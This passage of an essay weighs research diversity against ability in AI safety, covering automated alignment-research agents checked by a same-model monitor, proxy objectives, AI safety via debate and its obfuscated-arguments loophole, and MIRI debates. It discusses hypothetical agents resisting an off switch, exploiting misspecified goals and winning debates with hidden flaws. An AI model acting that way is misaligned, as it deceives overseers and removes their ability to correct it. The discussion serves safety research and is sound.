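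Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. The theorem assumes that every problem-solver sometimes fails, that whenever one is stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of the same problem-solver do no better than one. It follows that the full range of problem-solvers will always succeed together and that copies of the best one will not. Thompson argued that it does little more than restate its assumptions, and that the original version contained an error. The comparison also requires an unlimited supply of copies. With six distinct problem-solvers, for instance, it might compare fifty random picks with the fifty best out of 10,000 picks, which would almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one. This is unlike an employer's choice among job applicants, who are not copies of one another.

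She also denied that diversity explained the simulation's results. Hong and Page measured the difference between two lists by counting the positions where the entries differed. When Thompson built teams that scored as high as possible on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the results were due to randomness, since random choices often improve algorithms.

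Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that diversity was the explanation after all, and that the dispute showed the need for a clearer way to measure it. This seems right. On Hong and Page's measure, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as maximally different even though they contain the same steps, so a team can score highly on diversity and still have few ways to escape a dead end. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but thought her discussion of randomness valuable.

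Defending the explanation for Hong and Page's result does not show that the result holds generally. Mayo-Wilson, a philosopher who commented on the debate, takes them to have shown only that picking the best people is not, by definition, the best way to build a team, though it is still a good way to choose a relay team. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists conditions under which random teams tend to explore more than expert ones. These include a large supply of possible methods and a sufficiently rugged problem, meaning one with many partial solutions that look better than any similar alternative. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

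The value of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports from earlier research that diversity counts for more when people estimate a quantity, while ability counts for more in hard technical or mathematical problems. AI safety involves both kinds of task. A forecast of how fast AI will improve might gain a lot from varied forecasters, but a proof about a learning algorithm probably needs the person who is best at such proofs.

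### The price of variety

Most of these models leave out the ordinary difficulties of working with people who think differently. In the models, the doctors all understand one another's results immediately, and each problem-solver starts where the last one stopped. In practice, a logician and an experimentalist may need weeks to realize that they use the same word for different things. Newcomers also repeat earlier work, as the 2020 post acknowledged.

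Variety also means that some people work on poor ideas. In the chemists' example, nine of the 20 use a method that fails 70 percent of the time even with unlimited help. The community accepts this because the eleventh X-ray chemist adds little. In a field with a hundred possible approaches, most of them bad, spreading people evenly would leave every approach with too few people. Kitcher's argument supports backing a plausible alternative but gives no reason to back every approach.

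Differences in standards are perhaps the most awkward kind of diversity, because people who disagree about what counts as good work have trouble settling their other disagreements. But *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) presents a model in which scientists who apply different standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who all apply the same ones.

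### Research by copies of one model

AI systems that do alignment research are the closest real example of a field of identical workers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on teams of five agents, all running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one of ten faults in a smaller model, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

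Four other agents first wrote a literature survey for the team. Each of the team's five agents then read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the outcome on several tests. The result and code went to a common forum, where the other agents could build on them. A team continued until its scores stopped rising, or for at most 48 hours.

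The agents succeeded by the measures the researchers chose. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky attempts.

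Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the methods were by sorting them into families and calculating the entropy of the mixture, which is high when methods are spread evenly over many families and low when most belong to one. Entropy stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept rising. Teams that explored more broadly did not score better. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. On two faults, however, the agents switched to another kind of training when it worked better.

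Attempts to add variety had mixed results. Starting the five agents with five different human ideas did not improve their performance. In two other runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, the agents could use only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. These runs scored as well as or better than the ordinary runs. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

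Another experiment removed the forum, so the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results. They achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 percent with the forum. Zollman's ring of doctors might lead one to expect the opposite, but the result fits Rosenstock's finding that sharing helps when people can easily tell which option is better. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

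All five agents ran on the same model in every comparison. The experiments varied the agents' instructions and the information they could see, but did not test a team of five different models, which might have done better, worse or the same.

The agents were also trying to improve a reliable score, which makes a shared mistake easier to find. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks without such a score, where errors can get past flawed human judgement. In this study, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each run. If the agents tended to miss some kind of mistake, the checker could easily have missed it too.

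## How numerical analysis changes the argument about AI risk

Irving did not say in the 2020 forum exchange how he would adapt the classic arguments to the finite-error setting, where every quantity is slightly wrong. Adapting one of them shows how a researcher's tools can change which step of an argument looks doubtful.

Irving learned numerical methods before he worked on AI safety. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from an AI safety non-profit, lists a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and work on computational physics and geometry at Pixar, Weta Digital and elsewhere. At Google Brain he helped lead a project on neural networks that prove theorems. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and, according to his forum comment, left for DeepMind in 2019. He later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. By August 2026, when 80,000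 Hours interviewed him, he had co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems far more capable than people.

### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

A program that simulates smoke for a film divides the air into cells and time into short steps, then calculates each step from the one before. The result is always slightly wrong because the starting measurements are inexact, the cells only approximate a smooth flow, and the computer rounds its numbers. In numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with such calculations, researchers assume there will be some error and try to work out how large it can become.

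A problem's conditioning is how much its correct answer changes when the inputs change slightly. The lines y = x and y = 1.01x − 1 cross at x = 100, but if the second line's slope is really 1.02, they cross at x = 50. An error of one percent in the slope makes the computed answer twice the correct one, and a better program wouldn't help, because the crossing point itself is that sensitive to the slope. The lines y = x and y = 1 − x cross at x = 0.5, and a one percent error in the second line's slope moves that point by only half a percent.

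Accuracy also depends on whether the method is stable, meaning that its steps don't amplify earlier errors. For example, one sequence starts at about 0.6321206, and term number n equals 1 minus n times the term before it. All the true terms lie between 0 and 1. A calculation that starts from 0.6321, which is correct to four decimal places, multiplies the small error by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. At the tenth term it gives about −74.5, when the true value is about 0.084. The same rule is stable when run backwards. If the calculation starts by guessing that the twentieth term is 0, when it is really about 0.046, each step back divides the error by 20, then 19, then 18, and so on. By the tenth term the answer is correct to twelve decimal places, even though the starting error was much larger.

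In a simpler case, the error is multiplied by the same factor at every step. After 50 steps, an initial error of 0.01 becomes about 1.17 if the factor is 1.1, or about 0.00005 if it is 0.9. Extra care at the start doesn't help much if errors grow, because an initial error one tenth as large reaches the same size only about 24 steps later.

Irving thinks about training AI in much this way. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to have models help supervise the training of stronger models. He doubts anyone will be able to specify in time exactly what goals a superintelligent system should have. He hopes nobody will need to, because models that start out close enough to good behaviour may correct one another's faults and move closer to it. But small faults could also grow from one round of training to the next, and he does not claim to know which will happen.

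### When a slightly wrong objective is good enough

A numerical analyst who is told that a slightly wrong objective can end badly would ask how large the error is, and for which options. The answer that follows is only an illustration of how someone with Irving's tools might approach the question, and Irving has not published it.

Suppose that an AI system chooses among many options. Each option has a true value, V, and a proxy score, P, and the system picks the option with the highest score. Assume that the score is never more than e away from the true value, for any option at all. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the one the system picks. Then:

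- V(c) ≥ P(c) − e, because the score of c is wrong by at most e.
- P(c) ≥ P(b), because the system picked c.
- P(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the score of b is wrong by at most e.

Together these give V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so the system loses at most 2e by following the proxy. The proof doesn't depend on the strength of the optimizer, so the limit is the same whether the system searches ten options or a trillion.

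The argument's conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about e. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 100, and option x has a true value of x − 0.05x². The best choice is x = 10, which is worth 5. The table compares two proxies for the true value, x − 0.04x² and plain x.

| Option x | True value | Score under x − 0.04x² | Score under x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
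| 12.5 | 4.69 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 100 | −400 | −300 | 100 |

Suppose a system can choose any x from 0 to 100, and the true value of its choice is x − 0.05x², which peaks at 5 when x is 10. A system that maximizes the proxy x − 0.04x² chooses 12.5 and gets a true value of 4.69, nearly the best possible. A system that maximizes the proxy x chooses 100 and gets −400. Both proxies are within 0.2 of the true value for every x up to 2, so someone who tested them only in that range might think either was fine.

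The better proxy is also inaccurate in places. At x = 100 it is wrong by 100 points, but this does no harm because the score there is still so bad that no optimizer would choose it. The proof uses the error at only two options, the truly best one and the one the system picks. The dispute about wrong objectives is therefore about whether the error stays small at the options that optimization reaches.

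More optimization can also improve results before it makes them worse. Suppose a system always maximizes the same proxy, x. If it can reach only numbers up to 10, it gets the best possible result. If it can reach 20, it scores zero, and if it can reach 100, it does enormous damage. The classic argument still works in this form, but it needs a separate reason to think that a capable system will reach options where the proxy is badly wrong.

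Irving gave 80,000 Hours some examples of this. A program trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a stronger one. At DeepMind, he worked on Sparrow, a language model trained mostly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should carry good behaviour into new settings more reliably. Irving agreed that they might, but thought companies were counting on it too much. These examples are recollections from an interview, and they show that errors can be large in unfamiliar settings, not that they will be catastrophic.

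One remedy is to check the true value along the way. Someone who increases x in steps of 2 and checks the true value each time will see it rise to 5 at x = 10 and fall to 4.8 at x = 12, and can then turn back having lost only 0.2. This is the advantage of gradual progress that Garfinkel described. The remedy works only if somebody can measure the true value and a step too far does no lasting damage.

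Irving doubts the second condition for very capable systems. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine that companies fail equally often, say 20 percent of the time, at making new models capable and at making them safe. When a company fails at capability, it gets a weak model, which it notices and fixes, but a failure of safety might produce a model that takes over the world, leaving people unable to correct the error.

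### A flaw that neither debater can find

Irving's research is largely about answers that people can't check directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped that judging a debate would be easier than answering the question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical software example of how this could work. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI looks for faults. The second claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

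The 2018 paper supported the idea with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the theorem, the judge can do only fairly short calculations. With perfect debaters, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that the theory left out many important considerations. Their only experiment used small images of handwritten digits, and they had not yet tested debate in ordinary language.

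People soon found a way to cheat in these debates. Irving had hired Beth Barnes to run experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. He told 80,000 Hours that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. If the honest debater said there had to be a flaw somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had fixed several other weaknesses in the debates but not this one, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

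An exact example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so can only challenge a range at random. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, for five divisions in all, the honest debater has one chance in 100,000 of reaching the mistake.

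In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in enough detail for a human to judge. A programmer, for example, would have to document every part of the program in advance. This requirement removes the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge can skip to the step in dispute.

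### Arguments that tolerate small errors

In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends the subclaim by breaking it down further. The human judge decides at the last level. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction.

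This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, neither debater can tell which, and Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, or about 0.01 if she hides the flaw again at the next level, and she earns almost nothing.

But Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If her conclusion depends on all ten subclaims and all are true, Bob can still pretend that one of them is false without saying which. Each of his probabilities is then wrong by only 0.1, but his verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. If the chance of a wrong answer is at most ε for each subclaim, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. This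 must hold for every ε and every way the wrong answers might occur together.

They illustrate it with studies of a drug. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that the drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Overturning 20 of the 80 at random would always leave the studies evenly split, so the conclusion would fail every time. Each of the 80 has a one-in-four chance of being overturned. The conclusion's error is therefore four times the error in each study, so ρ is 4. It would also be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions. An argument that needed all 120 studies to be right would have a ρ of 120.

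ρ measures what numerical analysts call conditioning, since it limits how much an error in the inputs can change the answer. Errors can grow by a factor of ρ at every level of the debate. Over five levels, a ρ of 4 allows them to grow by a factor of about 1,000, and a ρ of 10 by a factor of 100,000. Ignoring constant factors, this total growth is also the number of debates developers would need to run before training got a useful signal. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims at every level, debate therefore does no better than challenging subclaims at random. ρ is at least 1 whenever some combination of wrong answers could change the conclusion, so a debate can slow the growth of errors but not shrink them.

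The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can guarantee a minimum average score whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average score below that minimum, even if her argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the system less useful but does not allow false arguments to succeed. Correct arguments that depend on every detail, such as most mathematical proofs, would fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check mathematical steps separately, leaving debate for messier evidence.

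The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds one. The recommended training method updates Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The proof's upper limit on Bob's size also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few at each level.

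In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrongly defined the stability condition using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, from universities in California and Texas, found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors. People outside the original group corrected a shared error, as advocates of diversity would hope, but they could do so because they were good at the same kind of mathematics and because everyone accepts the same standard of correctness for a theorem.

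Several papers have followed up on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving wrote with Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton, outlines how debate might contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and others published *Debate is efficient with your time* in February 2026, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, followed in September. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the safety case still has many gaps. One is that human judges may make systematic errors, which, like the shared errors in a group's forecasts, do not average out.

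In August 2026, after the correction, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He added that current models can sustain only a few turns of debate before their accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours. The theorem's conclusion depends on certain conditions, and nobody has yet shown that real debates between language models meet them.

### Tools, colleagues or taste

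The record doesn't support a direct link between Irving's training and the stability condition, although numerical analysts do study how errors spread. The 2018 theorem assumes that every claim is either true or false and that the debaters play perfectly, which is far from a finite-error setting. The stability condition appeared seven years later in a paper with several authors, after Barnes's experiments had exposed the problem it addresses. Its proof draws on game theory and machine learning, and the condition matches a quantity from the study of logical functions, so someone with no background in simulation could have arrived at it.

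Irving's work with Christiano also makes it harder to tell whether his tools shaped his views. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when he reached OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language models to break problems into parts. In 2022 Irving told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that he, Christiano and Amodei had studied safety algorithms through thought experiments and small mathematical models before trying them on language. He also said in the forum exchange that Christiano shared his sense for numerical algorithms. Their common tools could explain any agreement between them, but so could months of conversation. Irving also disliked MIRI's approach from the start, so taste may have led him to colleagues who thought as he did.

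People who worked together still disagreed. Irving recalled discussing one disagreement with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving expected its behaviour to change once it passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that range. He attributes some of his distrust to his experience of training models, which is closer to an effect of tools than of colleagues. But he also credits AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with persuading him that explicit reasoning combined with learned intuition could achieve a great deal, a lesson anyone in the field could have drawn, whatever their training.

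Separating these causes would require comparing people with the same training who joined different groups, and people with different training who joined the same group. A single career can't separate them, but it can show that a person's tools don't determine their conclusions. Irving habitually asks how errors behave, yet he is no less worried than the founders' readers. He told 80,000 Hours that the story of instrumental convergence is "basically right", that he thinks superintelligence is most likely within two to three years, and that the time to slow down is now.

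Irving also now thinks a broader range of research deserves support than his early dislike of MIRI would suggest. Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning and decision-making that MIRI pursued for years. Irving told 80,000 Hours that such work might help explain how models reason about themselves. He also said that Resolution's researchers should not all agree on how its projects fit together.

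## Recorded disagreements between MIRI and machine-learning researchers

The debate between MIRI and its critics provides more people to compare than Irving's career alone. They argued for a decade in meetings, interviews and comment threads, and much of it is on record. If tools shape beliefs, people should disagree where their methods differ, and people with the same training should usually take the same side.

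### Reasoning about facts nobody has computed

MIRI's main research programme was highly reliable agent design, an attempt to give a complete and principled account of how an ideal system would reason and make decisions. One problem MIRI studied in this programme was logical uncertainty, or how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not yet computed.

Nobody has computed the quintillionth decimal digit of pi. A sensible person would give it a 10 percent chance of being a 7, because each digit makes up about a tenth of those computed so far. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires anyone who is certain of some statements to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability that it is a 7 must be either 0 or 1, and an agent that hasn't computed the digit doesn't know which.

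In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer called logical induction. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market for tickets that each pay a dollar if a given statement is true. The agent sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the agent kept pricing tickets at 20 cents when each said that a particular digit of pi is a 7. A trader could sell it tickets on one digit after another, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and gain about 10 cents per ticket. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, but MIRI counted it as serious progress on at least two of its open problems.

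In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, explained why such work should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that could play perfectly given unlimited time to search the possible moves. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. It did not search every possibility, but its programmers needed the idea of a search.

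Soares thought AI was still missing ideas of this kind. He wrote that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could program a machine to make as much diamond as possible. The machine would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still identify them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles.

He also thought that testing alone would miss some failures. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

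A reader replied that modern machine learning is more like computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people compare techniques by experiment. This view resembles the finite-error reasoning that Irving brought from his work in graphics. The reader suggested testing safety on groups of childlike AIs and keeping the safest designs as the systems grew more intelligent.

Soares answered that he didn't expect exact solutions either and would happily accept a statistical one, but that approximation was no reason to give up on theory. He said programmers in the 1970s had relied on improvised rules until Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertainty with probabilities and graphs. The reader countered that improvised rules went on dominating computer vision and most other important fields for decades. The reader added that neural networks were only then replacing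 these rules and that, as far as the reader knew, most robots still ran on them. Both accepted approximation but disagreed about whether theory had to come before practice.

### Five people in October 2013

The longest record of such a disagreement is from a conversation about MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists five participants. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, represented MIRI. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who later became chief executive of Anthropic.

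In the transcript from MIRI (2014), the two sides largely agreed on what people were likely to build. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a clumsy combination of machine learning and narrow programs. MIRI wanted somebody to build a different kind of system, designed for safety from the ground up, because Yudkowsky knew of no way to make a finished system safe. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development they could add it.

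Amodei asked whether a vision program that nobody fully understood would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to include one if it only informed the AI's beliefs. He was nervous about learned components that chose actions, especially ones that changed the AI's own code.

They also disagreed about what tests can guarantee. Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 successful trials, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, provided that all the trials came from the same barrel. This roughly matches Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of failure after n successes and no failures at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here. The rule does not cover trials from a different barrel, and Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to change the conditions completely.

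He also worried about small risks that recur. If each change to an AI's code had an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes with its goals intact would be about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). He therefore wanted something like a proof at the core of the system to cover the AI's own reasoning, while the AI used probabilities to reason about the outside world.

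Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because it can only produce smiles by pleasing them. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would be a strangely bad design. Yudkowsky said the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

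He treated goals and beliefs differently because "reality bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will make bad predictions and can correct itself, but no prediction fails just because a tenth of its goals are wrong. Steinhardt pointed out that researchers already had programs that inferred a driver's goals by watching the driver. Yudkowsky noted that people had labelled the types of road in advance, and he doubted that commercial work would extend this to human values before a sudden jump in capability.

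Their different training showed most clearly when Yudkowsky asked how to design an AI that can rewrite itself but has no reason to remove its off switch. Steinhardt proposed that the program check an input every thousand or so instructions and stop if it read a 1. He was sure that specialists in program verification, who prove that software does what its specification requires, had solved minor variations of this problem. Yudkowsky objected that the check was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind could build another machine without the check.

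Suppose an agent that wants to stack blocks expects to stack ten if it keeps working and four if somebody switches it off. Code that makes it stop when someone presses the switch doesn't change its preference for ten over four, so it still has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. Steinhardt agreed that his design would have this flaw. He thought other problems had to come first, such as how an AI represents itself as part of its environment. He also objected that the phrase "rational agent" assumed too much about what AI would be like.

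Steinhardt started by looking for a property of the program, while Yudkowsky started by asking what the agent would prefer. Their tools seem to have influenced these starting points. The two came to agree on what the problem was, but still disagreed about whether anyone should work on it yet.

Because of his training, Steinhardt also knew more about current machine learning. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky admired the newer deep belief networks, whose inner workings he thought were easier to inspect, but Steinhardt said these were neural networks under a new name.

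Amodei thought the central disagreement was over how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning understandable and how much effort developers would put into it. Yudkowsky agreed that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, this would be the reason. But he said developers usually found something that worked first and tried to understand it afterwards.

Another disagreement, over whether AI would advance in a sudden jump, had little to do with logic or statistics. Yudkowsky expected a jump, so he did not expect AI to cause a series of gradually worse disasters before the fatal one. He said he would be much more optimistic if he did. Hanson, an economist, argued against the jump without using either side's tools.

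Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge other people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered settled. He added that MIRI was ignoring entire academic fields, each of which probably contained at least one good idea. Yudkowsky said he could see how it looked that way from outside. He complained that, unlike computer security experts, people who proposed safe designs rarely tried to break them.

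Three months later, in *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed how to interest other researchers. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps bigger obstacles for MIRI than the number of unfamiliar steps in its argument. He would have started with the danger of software errors in autonomous systems that people increasingly relied on. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but said some people weren't excited about it.

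### A funder's doubts about the programme

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote that he and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for highly reliable agent design. They found the results unpersuasive and settled on a simpler case. It held that advanced AI might at some point become impossible to correct, and that designers without a satisfying account of how it should reason would make mistakes, even minor ones of which could be catastrophic.

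Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also respected MIRI's staff, and their confidence in the programme made him view it more favourably. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone fix or prevent a fault in a real AI system. He doubted that such axioms would describe neural networks well, or that practical systems would have the resources to follow them.

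He also thought it looked more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied heavily on Christiano, who compared good behaviour to a large crater. Christiano hoped that a system starting anywhere inside the crater would ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, which would move it closer to the centre, so that its errors would shrink, in the language of numerical analysis.

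Dewey estimated that if the programme matured and little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for other alignment research.

He gave most weight to the opinions of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who were much less enthusiastic than MIRI. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had also reviewed some of MIRI's papers, mostly without enthusiasm. He didn't think the reviewers had simply misunderstood, because they described the papers accurately and some were impressed by one paper. But he saw a possible counterexample in MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

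This evidence is weaker if training shapes research taste, since reviewers from one discipline may share a blind spot. Dewey did not treat the reviewers' verdict as final. He thought MIRI's size was about right, because few other people would do this work and a 10 percent chance of success was worth some money. Kitcher's chemists had the same reason for keeping a few people on the less likely method.

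Soares replied that some small early decisions are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. But he did not expect AI would have to be free of bugs. He thought even a serious design flaw would most likely just stop the system from working.

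### Whether today's methods can be made safe

By the end of the decade, much of the argument was about prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. In his newsletter, Shah summarised AI Impacts' interviews with four people who were fairly optimistic about it: himself, Christiano, Hanson and Gleave. All four doubted the sudden jump, expected safety to become easier to study as AI advanced, and thought ordinary machine-learning researchers would eventually work on it.

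Shah's optimism came mostly from expecting early warnings that people would not ignore. He gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. But if AI made a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, though he was very unsure of this figure. His view, like Yudkowsky's, therefore depended on whether AI would make such a jump, and the two were much closer when they assumed the same answer.

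Shah also doubted the picture of AI in many of the classic arguments, in which one part of a system represents its goal and another represents the world. He thought systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like collections of rules of thumb that happened to earn high rewards. He didn't accept "realism about rationality", roughly the idea that a neat theory could describe good reasoning, but suspected that many pessimists did. Researchers' training may matter most on this question. Someone who has spent years proving theorems about ideal agents has more reason to expect real minds to resemble them, although people who already expect this may also be the ones who choose such work.

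According to Shah's summary, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. He thought that people usually either solve a clearly stated problem about algorithms within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Shah thought this rule did not apply because nobody had stated alignment clearly enough. Gleave thought there was about a 10 percent chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI suggested. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AGI would come from small variations on current techniques, and Shah gave about 30 percent. All four were selected for their optimism, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other researchers thought.

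MIRI had meanwhile become more pessimistic. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (Yudkowsky, 2021) records a conversation between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous guests in September 2021. MIRI (2021) later reported that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him. In an angry comment on the discussion, one alignment researcher wrote that only Yudkowsky and a core group at MIRI believed prosaic alignment was impossible. The commenter said that every other researcher they knew, including Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard. The commenter soon apologised for the tone.

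Some readers thought the comment misdescribed the disagreement. They read Yudkowsky as saying that people were very unlikely to succeed in time, not that success was impossible. One reader compared the work to building a bridge to the moon, where better metals would make a taller tower but the moon would still move. Another warned that the number of researchers who hold a view is weak evidence for it, because selection effects influence who enters the field. The comment is better evidence that MIRI's pessimism was unusual among the researchers the commenter knew than that it was wrong.

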